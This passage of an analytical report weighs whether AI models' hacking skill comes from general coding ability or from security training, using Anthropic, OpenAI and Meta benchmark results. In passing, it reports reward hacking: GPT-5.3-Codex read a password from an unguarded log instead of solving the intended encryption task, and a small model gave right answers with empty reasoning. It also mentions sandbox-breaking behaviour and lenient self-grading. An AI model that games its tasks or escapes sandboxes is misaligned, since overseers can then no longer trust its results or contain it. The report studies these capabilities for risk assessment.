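| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

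The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced 109 more exploits than Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 produced 199 more than Opus 4.8, so Opus 5 closed 109/199, or 55%, of the gap.

The 99% for finding flaws probably overstates Opus 5's ability, because the test no longer seems to distinguish between strong models. Mythos 5.1, a later model that is much better at exploitation, reached only 78.7%, and Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored within 1.3 percentage points of each other. They may be equally good at finding flaws, or the remaining targets may be out of reach for all three. Outside the test, discovery has continued to improve. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that Mythos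 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results in scans of Firefox.

The number of full exploits in OSS-Fuzz is too small to measure the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 well. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would split 17 exploits at least as unevenly as 4 to 13 about 5% of the time. Anthropic also used only nine CyScenarioBench challenges, so each is worth 11.1 percentage points, which is more than Opus 5's whole gain over Opus 4.8, from 31% to 41%. Both scores could easily be quite different if the test were repeated.

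A more reliable pattern appears when the results for partial and complete success stand side by side.

| Test | Share of the gap closed, partial success | Share of the gap closed, full exploits |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | 99% (any score) | 31% |
| ExploitBench | 87% (average flags captured) | 75% |
| Firefox 147 | 87% (register control or better) | 55% |

In all three tests, Opus 5 comes closer to Mythos 5 on partial success than on full exploits. Each test uses a different set of targets, so bad luck on one set can't explain the pattern. All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the difference, since the two models are only 0.66 flags out of 16 apart on ExploitBench.

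In the Firefox trials, Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 mainly in turning partial control into a finished exploit. Opus 5 got at least as far as controlling the registers in 218 of 250 trials, and completed the exploit in 60% of those. Mythos 5 got that far in 225 trials and completed the exploit in 98% of them. Opus 4.8 got that far in 172 and completed it in 13%.

Judging by its partial scores in the Firefox test, Opus 5 performs the early part of exploitation almost as well as Mythos 5 but often gets stuck in the later part. Anthropic interprets the scores as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. That interpretation fits the test less well, because the model is given the crashes, and gaining control of a register is already a step in exploiting one.

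### What Opus 5's improvement shows

Within eight weeks, the number of full exploits rose sixfold in the Firefox test and about fiftyfold on ExploitBench. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, these gains refute the strict targeted-training view, under which Opus 5 should have stalled at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest general improvements were in agentic coding (long programming tasks done with tools), computer use, and multi-step office work. These are close to the abilities that produce hacking skill, according to the byproduct view. Turning control of a register into a complete exploit takes many dependent steps, and a model that has become better at long programming tasks should lose track of them less often.

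Anthropic writes that any cyber skill in Sonnet 5 also likely comes from its general capabilities, and it found the model less capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. If all three models were trained without cyber tasks, something else must explain their very different results, and general ability is the obvious candidate.

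Opus 5 may also have learned some of its hacking from other models. Anthropic lists synthetic data generated by other models among its training material but does not name those models. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both existed before Opus 5 came out, and a company with a very strong model has good reason to train the next one on its solutions. For example, if Mythos 5 solved thousands of difficult debugging tasks in C and Opus 5 trained on records of that work, Opus 5 would have seen how an expert inspects memory, tests a guess and works around a failed attempt, even if nobody had labelled any of the tasks as security.

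A model can gain skills by training on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic warns about other developers doing this with Claude, because it can reproduce Claude's capabilities without the safeguards. It is unknown whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 on Mythos 5's outputs. If it did, Opus 5's gain would be weaker evidence that hacking ability is a byproduct of general coding skill, because part of the gain would come from whatever training Mythos 5 had received.

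Some of Opus 5's advantage may also come from memorizing published flaws. Carlini and colleagues warn that tests with known vulnerabilities make it hard to tell a new capability from a memorized solution. ExploitBench and the Firefox test both use flaws with public fixes, and Opus 5's training data run to May 2026. Memorization is less likely to explain the OSS-Fuzz result because models had to find flaws in fully patched programs, although Anthropic chose entry points where it already knew of inputs that caused crashes. Memorization also can't easily explain how a model completes the later steps of an exploit when a fix reveals only the flaw.

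### Why Opus 5 still trails at exploitation

Opus 5 is weaker at exploitation than Mythos 5, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents this weakness as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. This implies, but does not state, that Mythos 5 did receive such training. The gap between the models may reflect that difference in training, but differences in general ability or size could also produce it.

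General ability, at least as Anthropic measures it, explains little of the hacking gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models. On the company's version of the ECI, Opus 5 scores 160.73 (95% interval 157.35 to 167.11) and Mythos 5 scores 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46). The intervals are wide enough that Mythos 5 could well be somewhat stronger, but such similar scores can't predict that Mythos 5 would write 221 Firefox exploits and Opus 5 would write 131. The gap is larger with Mythos 5.1, which scores only 1.25 points above Opus 5 on the index but wrote 245 exploits in the Firefox test and more than twice as many as Opus 5 on ExploitBench.

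Skill at debugging doesn't explain the gap either. In Anthropic's CoBench test, a model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past moment and must find the cause of a fault that the company's engineers later solved. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 and slightly higher than Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic suspects the test may understate Mythos 5.1, which tends to run shorter investigations. Even so, Opus 5 seems at least as good as Mythos 5 at a task very close to ordinary debugging, while it is clearly worse at exploitation. The mixed view predicts this pattern if the difference in security training is real.

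Model size is harder to rule out. In a review of the Opus 5 system card, thezvi argues that a bigger model gains most on the most complex and dangerous tasks and much less on everyday work. If so, an index built from many benchmarks could rate a smaller model as equal to a bigger one even though it falls behind when dozens of difficult steps depend on each other. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, but price is only a rough guide to size because it also reflects efficiency and the company's profit margin.

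Anthropic's biology tests are some evidence that Mythos 5 has an advantage that benchmarks miss. Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology. It does not attribute that lead to leaving biology tasks out of Opus 5's training. If Mythos 5 is better at difficult, open-ended work in biology, the same strength may explain its lead in exploitation.

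According to thezvi, Anthropic attributes Opus 5's weakness in biology to unproductive checking of its own work and misjudging how much a task requires. The same habits could hurt its exploit writing. ExploitBench allows 300 turns per run, so a model that repeatedly rechecks the same memory address has fewer turns left for the final steps. If this explains much of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, extra time should help Opus 5 more.

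AISI found no comparable gap in its simulated networks. It tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three of these networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It concluded that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. Opus 5 finished one of the simulated networks, "The Last Ones", in 8 of 10 attempts. On the other two, it was slightly ahead by some measures and slightly behind by others.

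This is the only result here from a tester outside Anthropic, and the most favorable to the byproduct view. A model without deliberate cyber training matched the best hacking models at carrying out a whole operation. But AISI builds its ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can make progress without writing the kind of memory exploits that are difficult for Opus 5. Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 60% would have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding in at least 8 of them.

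AISI's results are compatible with Anthropic's exploit tests because the two measure different skills. They are harder to reconcile with CyScenarioBench, which covers whole operations like AISI's tests but puts Mythos 5 ahead by 13 percentage points. CyScenarioBench's monitoring and simulated employees may make it harder for a model that loses track of constraints. The disagreement could also reflect the choice of tasks, since one test has only nine challenges and the other only three networks.

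### How much the training claim can support

All of these comparisons depend on a claim about training that outsiders can't check. Anthropic sells Opus 5 with looser restrictions than Fable 5 and lets every customer use it to search source code for vulnerabilities. That decision is easier to defend if the model is good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them. This incentive makes independent confirmation desirable, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

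Anthropic also doesn't define "cybersecurity tasks". Consider three exercises that a developer might give a model:

- repair a C library that crashes on a malformed image
- construct an image that reproduces the crash
- use the crash to read a secret file

The first exercise is ordinary maintenance, and the last is clearly a cyber task. The second could be either, since programmers often need to reproduce a crash before they can fix it. SecurityWeek's phrase "offensive cyber tasks" would exclude only the last exercise and perhaps the second from training, while Anthropic's broader wording might exclude all three.

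Anthropic's choice of which tasks to remove could itself have produced this pattern. If it removed only the exploit exercises, Opus 5 would still have practiced recognizing and triggering memory errors, so it would naturally come close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws and fall behind at exploiting them. The 99% would then be partly the result of training on vulnerabilities, and would not show that models learn to find flaws just by learning to program. If Anthropic removed all three exercises, the same 99% would be strong evidence that this ability is a byproduct of general coding skill. Better benchmarks can't distinguish the two cases because the scores are the same in both.

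Anthropic ran every test in the comparison except AISI's ranges, which matters, though less than its control over the training. On ExploitBench, it used the standard set-up but raised the time limit from 5 to 12 hours, so its scores may not match those from other groups. On ExploitGym, the model under test also judges whether its own exploit used the intended flaw, so a model could score higher by judging itself leniently, without being better at hacking. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym with a two-hour limit, which is at least consistent with the ExploitBench result.

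These problems affect the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 less than the comparison with Mythos 5, because Anthropic ran the same tests on both Opus models and describes their training in the same way. Test bias would have to favor Opus 5 heavily to explain the increase from 2 full exploits to 99. A change in the training data between the two models, including data from Mythos 5, remains the most serious alternative explanation to general progress.

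### Opus 5.5 and the later Mythos models

Two months after Opus 5, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which no longer trailed the Mythos line. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. The table gives Anthropic's scores for two of those tests, with Opus 5.5's safeguards off. CVE Rediscovery measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again.

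| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |

Because CVE Rediscovery uses published flaws, a newer model could gain a few points if its training data includes more security advisories. This matters most for the 3-point difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 has a larger lead, missing about 190 of the vulnerabilities compared with about 342 for Opus 5.5. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model the firm tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

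Mythos 5.2's lead could be explained without security training, because the model is also stronger in general. According to thezvi, it gained almost five points over Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's version of the ECI and was well ahead of Opus 5.5. Its exploit results are less useful for comparing models, because ExploitBench is essentially saturated and ExploitGym includes some impossible tasks. Mythos 5.2 succeeded at 341 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks.

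Anthropic's descriptions of training become less informative with these models. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, which is a claim about general ability. Anthropic says in the cyber chapter of Mythos 5.1's system card that the model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released, but not whether it trained the model for them. The executive summary for Opus 5.5 has a paragraph on cyber tests much like the one for Opus 5, but without the sentence saying that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks. thezvi finds no meaningful change in Anthropic's general summary of the training for Mythos 5.2, and mentions no statement about training for cyber tasks when discussing the cyber results.

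The lack of a statement on whether Anthropic left cyber tasks out of training matters most for Opus 5.5, because the model's scores support opposite conclusions depending on the answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. If Anthropic again left out cyber tasks, then a model with about the same general ability as Mythos 5.1 also hacked about as well, as the byproduct view predicts. General progress would then have overcome Opus 5's weakness at exploitation within two months.

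If Anthropic instead added cyber tasks, Opus 5.5 would be evidence that security training can close most of the remaining gap very quickly. Anthropic included the sentence for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so its omission here is a slight reason to suspect that they added such tasks. But Anthropic could have dropped the sentence from the summary for many other reasons.

Opus 5.5 weakens the argument that size was the main obstacle. Anthropic says it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, so it is unlikely to be a much larger model, although using fewer tokens could also lower the cost. In his review of Opus 5, thezvi predicted that keeping models at Opus size and leaving out cyber training would not hold hacking ability down for long. He seems to have been right about size, but the training part depends on whether Anthropic was still leaving cyber tasks out.

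## What does deliberate security training add?

OpenAI has published nearly the reverse of Anthropic's experiment with Opus 5. In 2026 it trained several models specifically for security work, and for some of them it also reported the scores of the general model it started from. These pairs are easier to interpret than Opus 5 and Mythos 5 because the two models in each pair share most of their training. Academic and corporate researchers have also added security training to small open models and disclosed how much data they used.

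### Why security tasks suit reinforcement learning

Security tasks suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because success is easy to check and practice targets are plentiful. For the training to work, the model must also succeed at the tasks some of the time, and general coding skill helps it do so.

In one common method, the model attempts each task several times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task. The same is true if every attempt succeeds. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, used this method with five attempts per task and a pass-or-fail reward. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture of successes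 and failures is

1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5

| Chance of success per attempt | Share of tasks that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 23% |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts learns from about one task in 200, while a model that succeeds once in five learns from two tasks in three. The stronger model therefore learns from more than a hundred times as many tasks in the same collection. General skill and security training would then multiply each other's effects, as the mixed view (including Millidge's version) suggests. A developer could also have trained models on the same security tasks for years with little result, then seen hacking ability jump once its models could program well enough.

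An automatic check can still reward the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues found that their model learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, because the check covered only the answer, and they had to add a penalty for such reasoning. Similarly, in one of OpenAI's security tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to discover that a web server's encryption was faulty, but it instead intercepted traffic to a logging service and read the password there. Noticing an unguarded log is useful to an intruder, but a model that practiced on many such tasks might become better at exploiting practice environments than at breaking encryption.

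### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work, in February 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". OpenAI did not publish scores for a version without that training, so the nearest comparison is with the previous model in the series.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
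|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% |

The hacking score rose ten points while the programming score stayed flat, but the other two scores in the table rose even more. Better command-line skills, rather than security training, could explain the whole hacking gain, because OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks are themselves command-line work. The model gets a Linux machine with the usual security tools installed and has to run them.

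The size of the gain is also unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, reports no material change on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, where a model gets credit for solving a task at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI doesn't say in the launch announcement how it counted attempts, but if it counted single ones, the two results are compatible. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts has a 98.6% chance of solving it at least once in 12, so raising that 30% to 50% would barely affect the system card's measure. On this interpretation, GPT-5.3-Codex became more reliable at puzzles that its predecessor could already solve.

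GPT-5.3-Codex solved new problems in OpenAI's own cyber range, a set of 15 simulated attacks. It completed 12 of them at least once in 16 attempts, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one of the newly solved scenarios, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, so this looks like an improvement in exploit development. In another, the model had to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection. OpenAI describes the attack as fairly simple, but it took a lot of waiting, probing and trying again, so solving it looks more like a gain in autonomy.

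Irregular, the company behind CyScenarioBench, tested vulnerability research and exploitation, the skill closest to OpenAI's stated training. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72% of attempts on these challenges, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for the general GPT-5.2. On simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86%, above GPT-5.2-Codex at 68% but below GPT-5.2 at 100%. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool and the older models in its own software, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, training that greatly improved vulnerability discovery should have raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the vulnerability challenges, and these results give no sign that it did.

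### Fewer refusals or more skill?

General models refuse many security requests, including legitimate ones. A developer can therefore make a model much more useful to security professionals by training it to refuse less, even if its hacking ability doesn't improve. OpenAI released its next specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in two versions that partly separate the effect of fewer refusals from that of greater ability.

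The first was a preview in May 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that the company had mainly trained it to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. In one example, a user asks the model to try an exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 declines, even in the configuration for verified defenders, and offers safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a tool for the attack and tests it on a local copy of the vulnerable program.

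In June OpenAI replaced the preview with a full version that it called "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The preview's score in the table comes from SiliconANGLE (2026), and the other scores come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
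|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 25.95% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May preview | 81.9% | no score |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, June version | 85.6% | 39.5% |

On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw, training for permissiveness changed the result by one or two tasks out of 1,507. The further training behind the June version added about 56 solved tasks. The preview already refused less than GPT-5.5, so this later gain probably comes from greater skill rather than fewer refusals. GPT-5.5 had little room for improvement, and the June version cut its failures by about a fifth.

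The gain on ExploitGym is much larger, about 13.5 percentage points, but harder to interpret without a score for the preview. Some of it could come from fewer refusals, because a model is more likely to refuse to write a working exploit than to refuse to crash a program. OpenAI's default filters can't explain GPT-5.5's lower score, because the model produced no exploits in the benchmark's original tests with those filters on. But a model can also refuse a task without a filter.

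ExploitGym scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded about 13% of the time in the original tests with the filters off, but OpenAI's figure for the same model is nearly twice as high. Whatever OpenAI did differently therefore changed the score about as much as the special training did.

In August, OpenAI described its next specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It said it had built the model on the general GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it both to find unknown vulnerabilities and develop chains of exploits, and to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each model fulfilled requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled 95.0% of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%. Switching off the external safeguards raised Sol's figure only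 to 2.0%, so nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself.

The two GPT-5.6 models differed far less consistently in skill than in willingness.

| OpenAI's test | Better model | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.6-Cyber | It trained the model for exploit development |
| Finding unknown flaws in current open-source projects and rating their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber | The specialized training made the difference |
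| Finding flaws in a project and reporting them | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | The gap narrows when the models get 600 turns instead of 300 |

The ExploitBench result is surprising if security training helps most with exploitation. OpenAI describes ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym because more defenses stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. Sol came first, so refusals can't have lowered its score much. It evidently still writes exploits for a benchmark even though it turns down 98% of requests for advanced attack work, perhaps because the task is clearly set in a laboratory rather than on a live system.

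One explanation is that the training improved only the kinds of task it included. OpenAI reports something similar, saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on "some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for". ExploitGym may resemble those tasks more than ExploitBench does. OpenAI also mentions in its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol that it worked with the Berkeley researchers who created ExploitGym, as other leading developers did. Its engineers therefore knew well what that kind of test requires, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the benchmark.

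Another explanation is that GPT-5.6-Cyber runs out of turns. It reasons at greater length than Sol and uses more tokens, which does little harm in an open-ended search for flaws but can use up a 300-turn limit before an exploit is complete. The narrower gap at 600 turns supports this explanation. If it is right, GPT-5.6-Cyber may be better at exploitation than its ExploitBench score suggests, but its lead on the other tests may come partly from longer reasoning rather than security knowledge. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the two models at equal token use.

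GPT-5.6-Cyber has also found serious flaws in real software. In V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found an optimization that skipped a check when converting values to integers. An undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number, and a program that used this number as a position in a list could read or overwrite memory outside the list. The model found a second flaw that let an attacker escape the sandbox around V8's memory. OpenAI also reports more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could give an attacker higher privileges. These findings show that the model is capable, but not what the special training added, because OpenAI does not report giving Sol the same targets and budget.

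The comparison also covers only additional security training, and Sol may already have had plenty. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model it had trained directly to find vulnerabilities, which suggests that others followed. It has not said that it left such tasks out of its later general models. If Sol had already practiced on thousands of security tasks, a small difference between it and GPT-5.6-Cyber would only mean that further practice had diminishing returns.

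### Small models trained on security text

Researchers who train small open models disclose much more about their data. Yang and colleagues, most of them at the network company Cisco, describe the security model Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model trained with more openly available material. Both models have about 8 billion parameters.

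| | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | RedSage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Added text | 8 billion tokens, focused on security | 11.8 billion tokens, mostly on security |
| Fine-tuning | About 2 million examples, over a quarter of them on security | 266,000 security conversations, plus general examples |
| Later training | Reinforcement learning on security, mathematics and following instructions | Training on a general collection of preferred and rejected answers |
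| Best reported security result | 75.3% at classifying flaws, ahead of every other model tested | Up to 5.59 points above comparable models |
| General skills | About level with Llama's standard 8B model on most tests | Up to 5.05 points above comparable models |
| Tested on exploitation | No | No |

Security training can evidently bring a small model up to the level of a much larger one in a narrow field. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning's most impressive score is for matching descriptions of published vulnerabilities to categories in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It outperformed all 18 models that Yang and colleagues compared it with, including OpenAI's far larger GPT-5 models. On a set of questions about cyber threats, it scored 69.1%, practically the same as a Llama model with nine times as many parameters.

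It is harder to say how much of this came from the security data. Yang and colleagues report that their model scored 4.1 points higher on the threat questions than their earlier Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. But both models started from the same base model, which had already been trained on the 8 billion tokens of security text. The 4.1 points therefore measure what the new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added, and much of that training was unrelated to security.

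Neither model became noticeably worse at general tasks, and RedSage improved. This is useful to developers because training a model on one subject can make it worse at others. To prevent that, Suryanto and colleagues mixed general educational text into the security material and added general examples in fine-tuning. Those additions may also explain RedSage's better general scores, so the study doesn't show that learning about security makes a model better at other subjects.

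All ten security tests that Yang and colleagues used measure knowledge, classification or the analysis of written reports. Suryanto and colleagues trained RedSage on accounts of break-ins and descriptions of attack techniques, but tested it with multiple-choice and written questions. They left capture-the-flag collections such as Cybench out of their comparison of security benchmarks because those are interactive. Llama 3.1 8B, from the same family as Cisco's starting model, did well on Shanghai AI Lab's security quiz but solved no Cybench tasks. Scoring several points higher on the quiz would not necessarily have changed that.

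There is also a reason to expect the benefit of extra security *text* to shrink in larger models. Suryanto and colleagues collected most of their material by filtering FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens from the web. Their filter marked about 90 billion tokens (0.6%) as related to security, before they removed duplicates. That is more than seven times as much text as they used to train RedSage. A developer that trains a large model on the whole web therefore gives it far more security writing than either 8B model received in its special training. The small models may benefit because they retain so little of their original training text. This reasoning doesn't apply to practice on security tasks, which a model can't get from more web text.

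### Does coding-only training carry over?

If hacking ability comes from coding skill, a model trained mainly to program should hack better than its general abilities suggest. The models tuned for SWE-bench scored very low on CyberGym, which is some evidence against this prediction. But the general models that beat them differed from them in much more than coding practice. It would be better to compare each tuned model with the same model before tuning.

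Meta ran a broader set of tests on its Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters trained to write code and reason about what code does. Meta says the model outperforms open models of similar size on software engineering and competes with larger ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares its hacking ability with that of three other open models. Each model had ten attempts at every practical task, with 15 minutes per attempt.

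| Model | Security quiz | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | Average steps completed on Hack The Box machines | Exploitation tasks solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |

Meta tested four models on ten machines from Hack The Box, a platform where people practice breaking into prepared machines. It told the models which types of vulnerability were present and which steps to take. If a model failed a step, it was given the result and could continue to the next. None of the models completely took over any of the machines. Meta concludes that the Code World Model's hacking ability is comparable to or below that of the other models.

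Llama 4 Maverick's results seem at first to count against the idea that coding skill carries over to hacking. It is a general model, yet it beat the Code World Model, a coding model, on the quiz and the Hack The Box machines, and matched it on exploitation. The Code World Model led only on Cybench, by three tasks.

However, the Code World Model is much smaller than at least two of its competitors. It has 32 billion parameters, while Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, although Qwen3-Coder uses only about 35 billion at a time. The Code World Model matched it on Cybench, which could just as well mean that coding practice helps a small model a great deal. Meta would have had to include a general model of the same size to decide between these interpretations. Shanghai AI Lab did test one, Qwen3-32B, which solved seven Cybench tasks with one attempt at each. The Code World Model solved ten with ten attempts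 at each. The two groups used different software, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that concentrating on code brought a large advantage.

Some of the scores are probably too low. Meta gave the models only basic tools and noticed that they sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge without solving it, possibly because of their safety training. It also chose not to retrain any of them to remove such reluctance. All four models are far behind the best of 2026, and tests this hard for them are unlikely to show much difference between them. On the exploitation tasks, the best model solved only one more than the worst.

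According to Meta, the models failed at exploitation because they lost their way in long sequences of steps, guessed when they could have used a debugger, and could not invent techniques beyond the widely documented ones. Only the last is mainly a lack of security expertise. The other two would hurt a model in any long technical project, and they affected even the models trained specially for code. This fits the version of the byproduct view that emphasizes autonomy as well as programming. So does OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose results on simulated networks improved together with its command-line and computer skills while its software engineering score hardly changed.

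### Do later general models catch up?

A specialized model's advantage matters less if the next general model has it too. GPT-5.3-Codex is the easiest case to follow because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares it with two later general models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 came out first, and GPT-5.5 followed eleven weeks after GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
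|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber range, scenarios completed (of 15) | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | Never completed | Never completed | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts |

GPT-5.4 scored within one scenario of GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's range and higher on CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.5 scored higher than both on every test in the table. (AISI's own later figure for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" is 2 of 10.) GPT-5.5's success rate on Irregular's vulnerability research and exploitation challenges was 92%, compared with 72% for the earlier model, though Irregular may not have used exactly the same challenges both times. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's progress on the range to persistence at exploitation, which is at least partly a general ability.

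The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a more moderate conclusion. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models in the center's automated tests, but the center's security experts who worked with the model themselves saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5, a general model, had overtaken the specialized GPT-5.3-Codex, but perhaps by less than the benchmarks suggest.

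GPT-5.5 still had a weakness that more general skill had not removed. When OpenAI let it search widely used, well-defended software for days, it found promising memory errors but never completed a full attack. OpenAI identified judgment in exploit development as the main bottleneck. The model had trouble choosing which leads to pursue, turning crashes into control over memory, and discarding bugs useless to an attacker. Two months later, the specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber had its largest published gain on ExploitGym, which tests part of this work.

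GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over general models was also short-lived on at least one test. By August, seven weeks after the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber came out, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and reporting flaws in a project. OpenAI called Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity and said it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while generating about a third as many tokens.

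These cases show that security training brings a lead of months at most before a general model matches it, at least on the tests OpenAI has published. But security training may have helped the general models catch up. A company that has built a large set of security tasks for a specialized model can easily reuse them to train the next general one, along with examples of how the specialized model solved them. OpenAI has not said whether it does this. If it does, the later models' success would come partly from the same training, and a company that never built those tasks might not catch up as quickly.

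## Which hacking skills lag behind programming skill?

An average over many cyber tests can hide a skill that has barely improved. GPT-5.5, for example, scored higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on most tests but never completed an attack on well-defended software. If hacking ability comes with programming ability, the skills closest to programming should improve first and the others later. If it depends on security training, a skill could lag for as long as developers leave it out of that training.

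A model can also score low because its token budget was small, or because the test depends on something other than hacking skill, such as the model's willingness to try.

### From a crash to control

An attacker can easily crash the program from the earlier example, which reserves 16 bytes and then copies in millions of records. The program keeps writing until it reaches memory that the operating system hasn't given it, and the system stops it. To take control instead, the attacker has to end the copying early and know exactly what lies after the buffer.

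If the next few bytes hold the address of a function that the program will call later, overwriting them with random data makes the program jump to a meaningless address and crash. An attacker who overwrites them with the right address makes it jump to code of their choosing instead. To do this, the attacker has to place a useful object next to the buffer and find the address of the code they want to run. Most programmers never need to do either, because the language and the operating system manage memory for them.

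Modern systems have defenses, called mitigations, that make this harder. Address randomization loads the parts of a program at different places each time it starts. On a typical 64-bit Linux machine, a library can be in any of about 268 million positions, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw or trick that reveals an address. A stack canary is a secret value stored between a function's local data and its return address. An overflow would have to overwrite the canary to reach the return address, and the program stops if the canary has changed. V8 also has a heap sandbox, which keeps a corrupted object from reaching memory outside a fixed region.

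In ExploitBench, which leaves such defenses on, Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs of up to 300 turns on each of 41 V8 bugs. The table shows the number of bugs on which a model reached each stage at least once.

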